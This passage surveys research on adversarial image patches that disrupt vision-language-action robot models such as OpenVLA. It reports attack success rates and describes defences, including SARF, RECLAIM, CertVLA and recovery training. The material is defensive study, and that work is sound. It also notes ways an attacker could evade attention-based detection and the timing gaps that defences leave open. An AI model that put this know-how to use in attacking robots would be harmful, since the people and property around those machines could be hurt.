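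Keeping a robot's model secret is weak protection, because a patch made with one model can disrupt others. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes such a patch, made without the weights or training data of the other models it was tested on. One of these, Cosmos Policy, completed 1 of 60 simulated attempts with this patch in view, compared with 23 of 60 with the universal patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025).

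Xu and colleagues also propose a defence that retrains the image encoder to give a patched image the same features as the clean one. They train on every intermediate patch from the search and regularly restart from random colours, so that the encoder doesn't overfit to one patch.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* that where the model looks matters more. Their attack draws the model's attention to the patch while the model is choosing a movement. Their defence, SARF, keeps a copy of the original model as a teacher and trains the encoder so that the model stays close to the teacher in its features, its attention when choosing a movement, and the relations between the parts of the image that the instruction mentions.

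Under their attack, OpenVLA failed every LIBERO task. It failed 96.6% of the time on average with Xu and colleagues' defence and 28.6% with SARF, even though the team re-optimised the patch against the SARF model. The SARF model failed 23.5% of the time without a patch, so the attack added only about five percentage points. In the first LIBERO group, leaving out the attention goal raised failures under attack from 17.0% to 87.5%, which supports the team's explanation.

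A real robot arm did three tasks, 100 times each per condition. The undefended model succeeded 72% of the time without a printed patch in view and 23% with one. SARF raised the success rate with the patch to 65%. This is unusually good physical evidence for a patch defence, but every model faced the same printed patch, so the real-world test doesn't appear to include an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack in simulation was still designed to attract attention, and a patch that did harm in some other way might work better.

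*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot model to find the patch and edit it out, without retraining. Every 20 control steps, the program looks for places that keep attracting the model's attention, giving less weight to the arm and gripper, whose positions are known. It then tries up to nine edits on each suspicious region, such as greying, blurring or repainting it. It keeps an edit only if a different kind of edit shifts attention in a similar way. Of the edits it keeps, it favours those that draw attention away from the region and make the model more certain of its next movement.

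In simulation, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate under one attack from 0% to 52.9%. The rate was 40.8% with PAD, and 68.8% for the undefended model when no patch was present. On NORA, another robot model, RECLAIM raised success only from 37.1% to 40.1%. When no patch was present, RECLAIM lowered success on the long tasks from 50% to 30%.

Average time per control step rose from 265 to 549 milliseconds. The increase comes from the full searches, which take 5.9 seconds each, while the steps between them take no longer than usual. The team made all its patches in advance, without targeting RECLAIM. An attacker could add a penalty for attracting attention, which would test whether the patch can still do damage without drawing it.

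**Certifying the movement.** Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapt PatchCleanser's double masking to robots. Movements are lists of numbers, so two masked images will rarely give exactly the same answer. CertVLA accepts the movement Aᵢ, predicted with mask i, if adding any second mask j changes it only a little:

d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ(Qᵢⱼ + ε) for every j

d is the average difference between the movements, and Qᵢⱼ reflects how much this pair of masks normally changes a movement without a patch. The tolerance τ comes from other attack-free runs, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero elsewhere in the method. One of the second masks must cover the patch, so an accepted movement is close to one that the patch cannot have influenced. The method certifies the whole task only if every decision passes.

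The certificate guarantees only a similar movement. That guarantees success only if every run of sufficiently similar movements completes the task, which Lu and colleagues state as a separate condition.

CertVLA also checks each decision during the run, while the patch may be in view. With OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, 94% of simulated runs under patch attack succeeded with a certificate. Unlike PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, that figure isn't a lower bound for all permitted patches, because a different patch could make more decisions fail the check.

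On a real robot arm, another model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch and 4 of 10 with one. With CertVLA, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with a patch, and 3 of those 6 successes had a certificate. Ten trials are too few to distinguish a gain of two from chance.

Computing time could be a problem too. With 64 masks, each decision needs at least 66 runs of the model, which would take about 17 seconds if done one after another at the speed Zhu, Guo and colleagues measured for OpenVLA. Running the masked images in parallel would shorten this, and some models need fewer decisions because they plan several movements at once.

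Removing a patch may come too late to save the task, because the robot may already have knocked over the cup it was meant to lift. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this by saving the simulator's state at different moments, removing the patch and letting OpenVLA-OFT carry on from there. For comparison, it also tested random errors as large as those the patch caused, errors that always pushed in one direction, and a patch with random content. The table gives the share of LIBERO-Long tasks that the robot could still complete.

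| Time after the patch took effect | Adversarial patch | Random errors | Errors in one direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 s | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

Adversarial patches evidently lead the robot into situations that are harder to recover from than those caused by ordinary errors of the same size. RECLAIM searches every 20 steps, which would be once per second at the speed of this simulated robot. If RECLAIM's tasks were equally fragile, a patch that appeared just after one search could make more than a third of them fail before the next.

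Wu, Guo and colleagues also trained the model on the situations that attacks lead to, so it could recover with the patch still in view. Switching to this version after 0.4 seconds raised success on the long tasks from 7.7% to 47.4%, but switching later helped much less. They used only digital patches, placed at a fixed position in the image.
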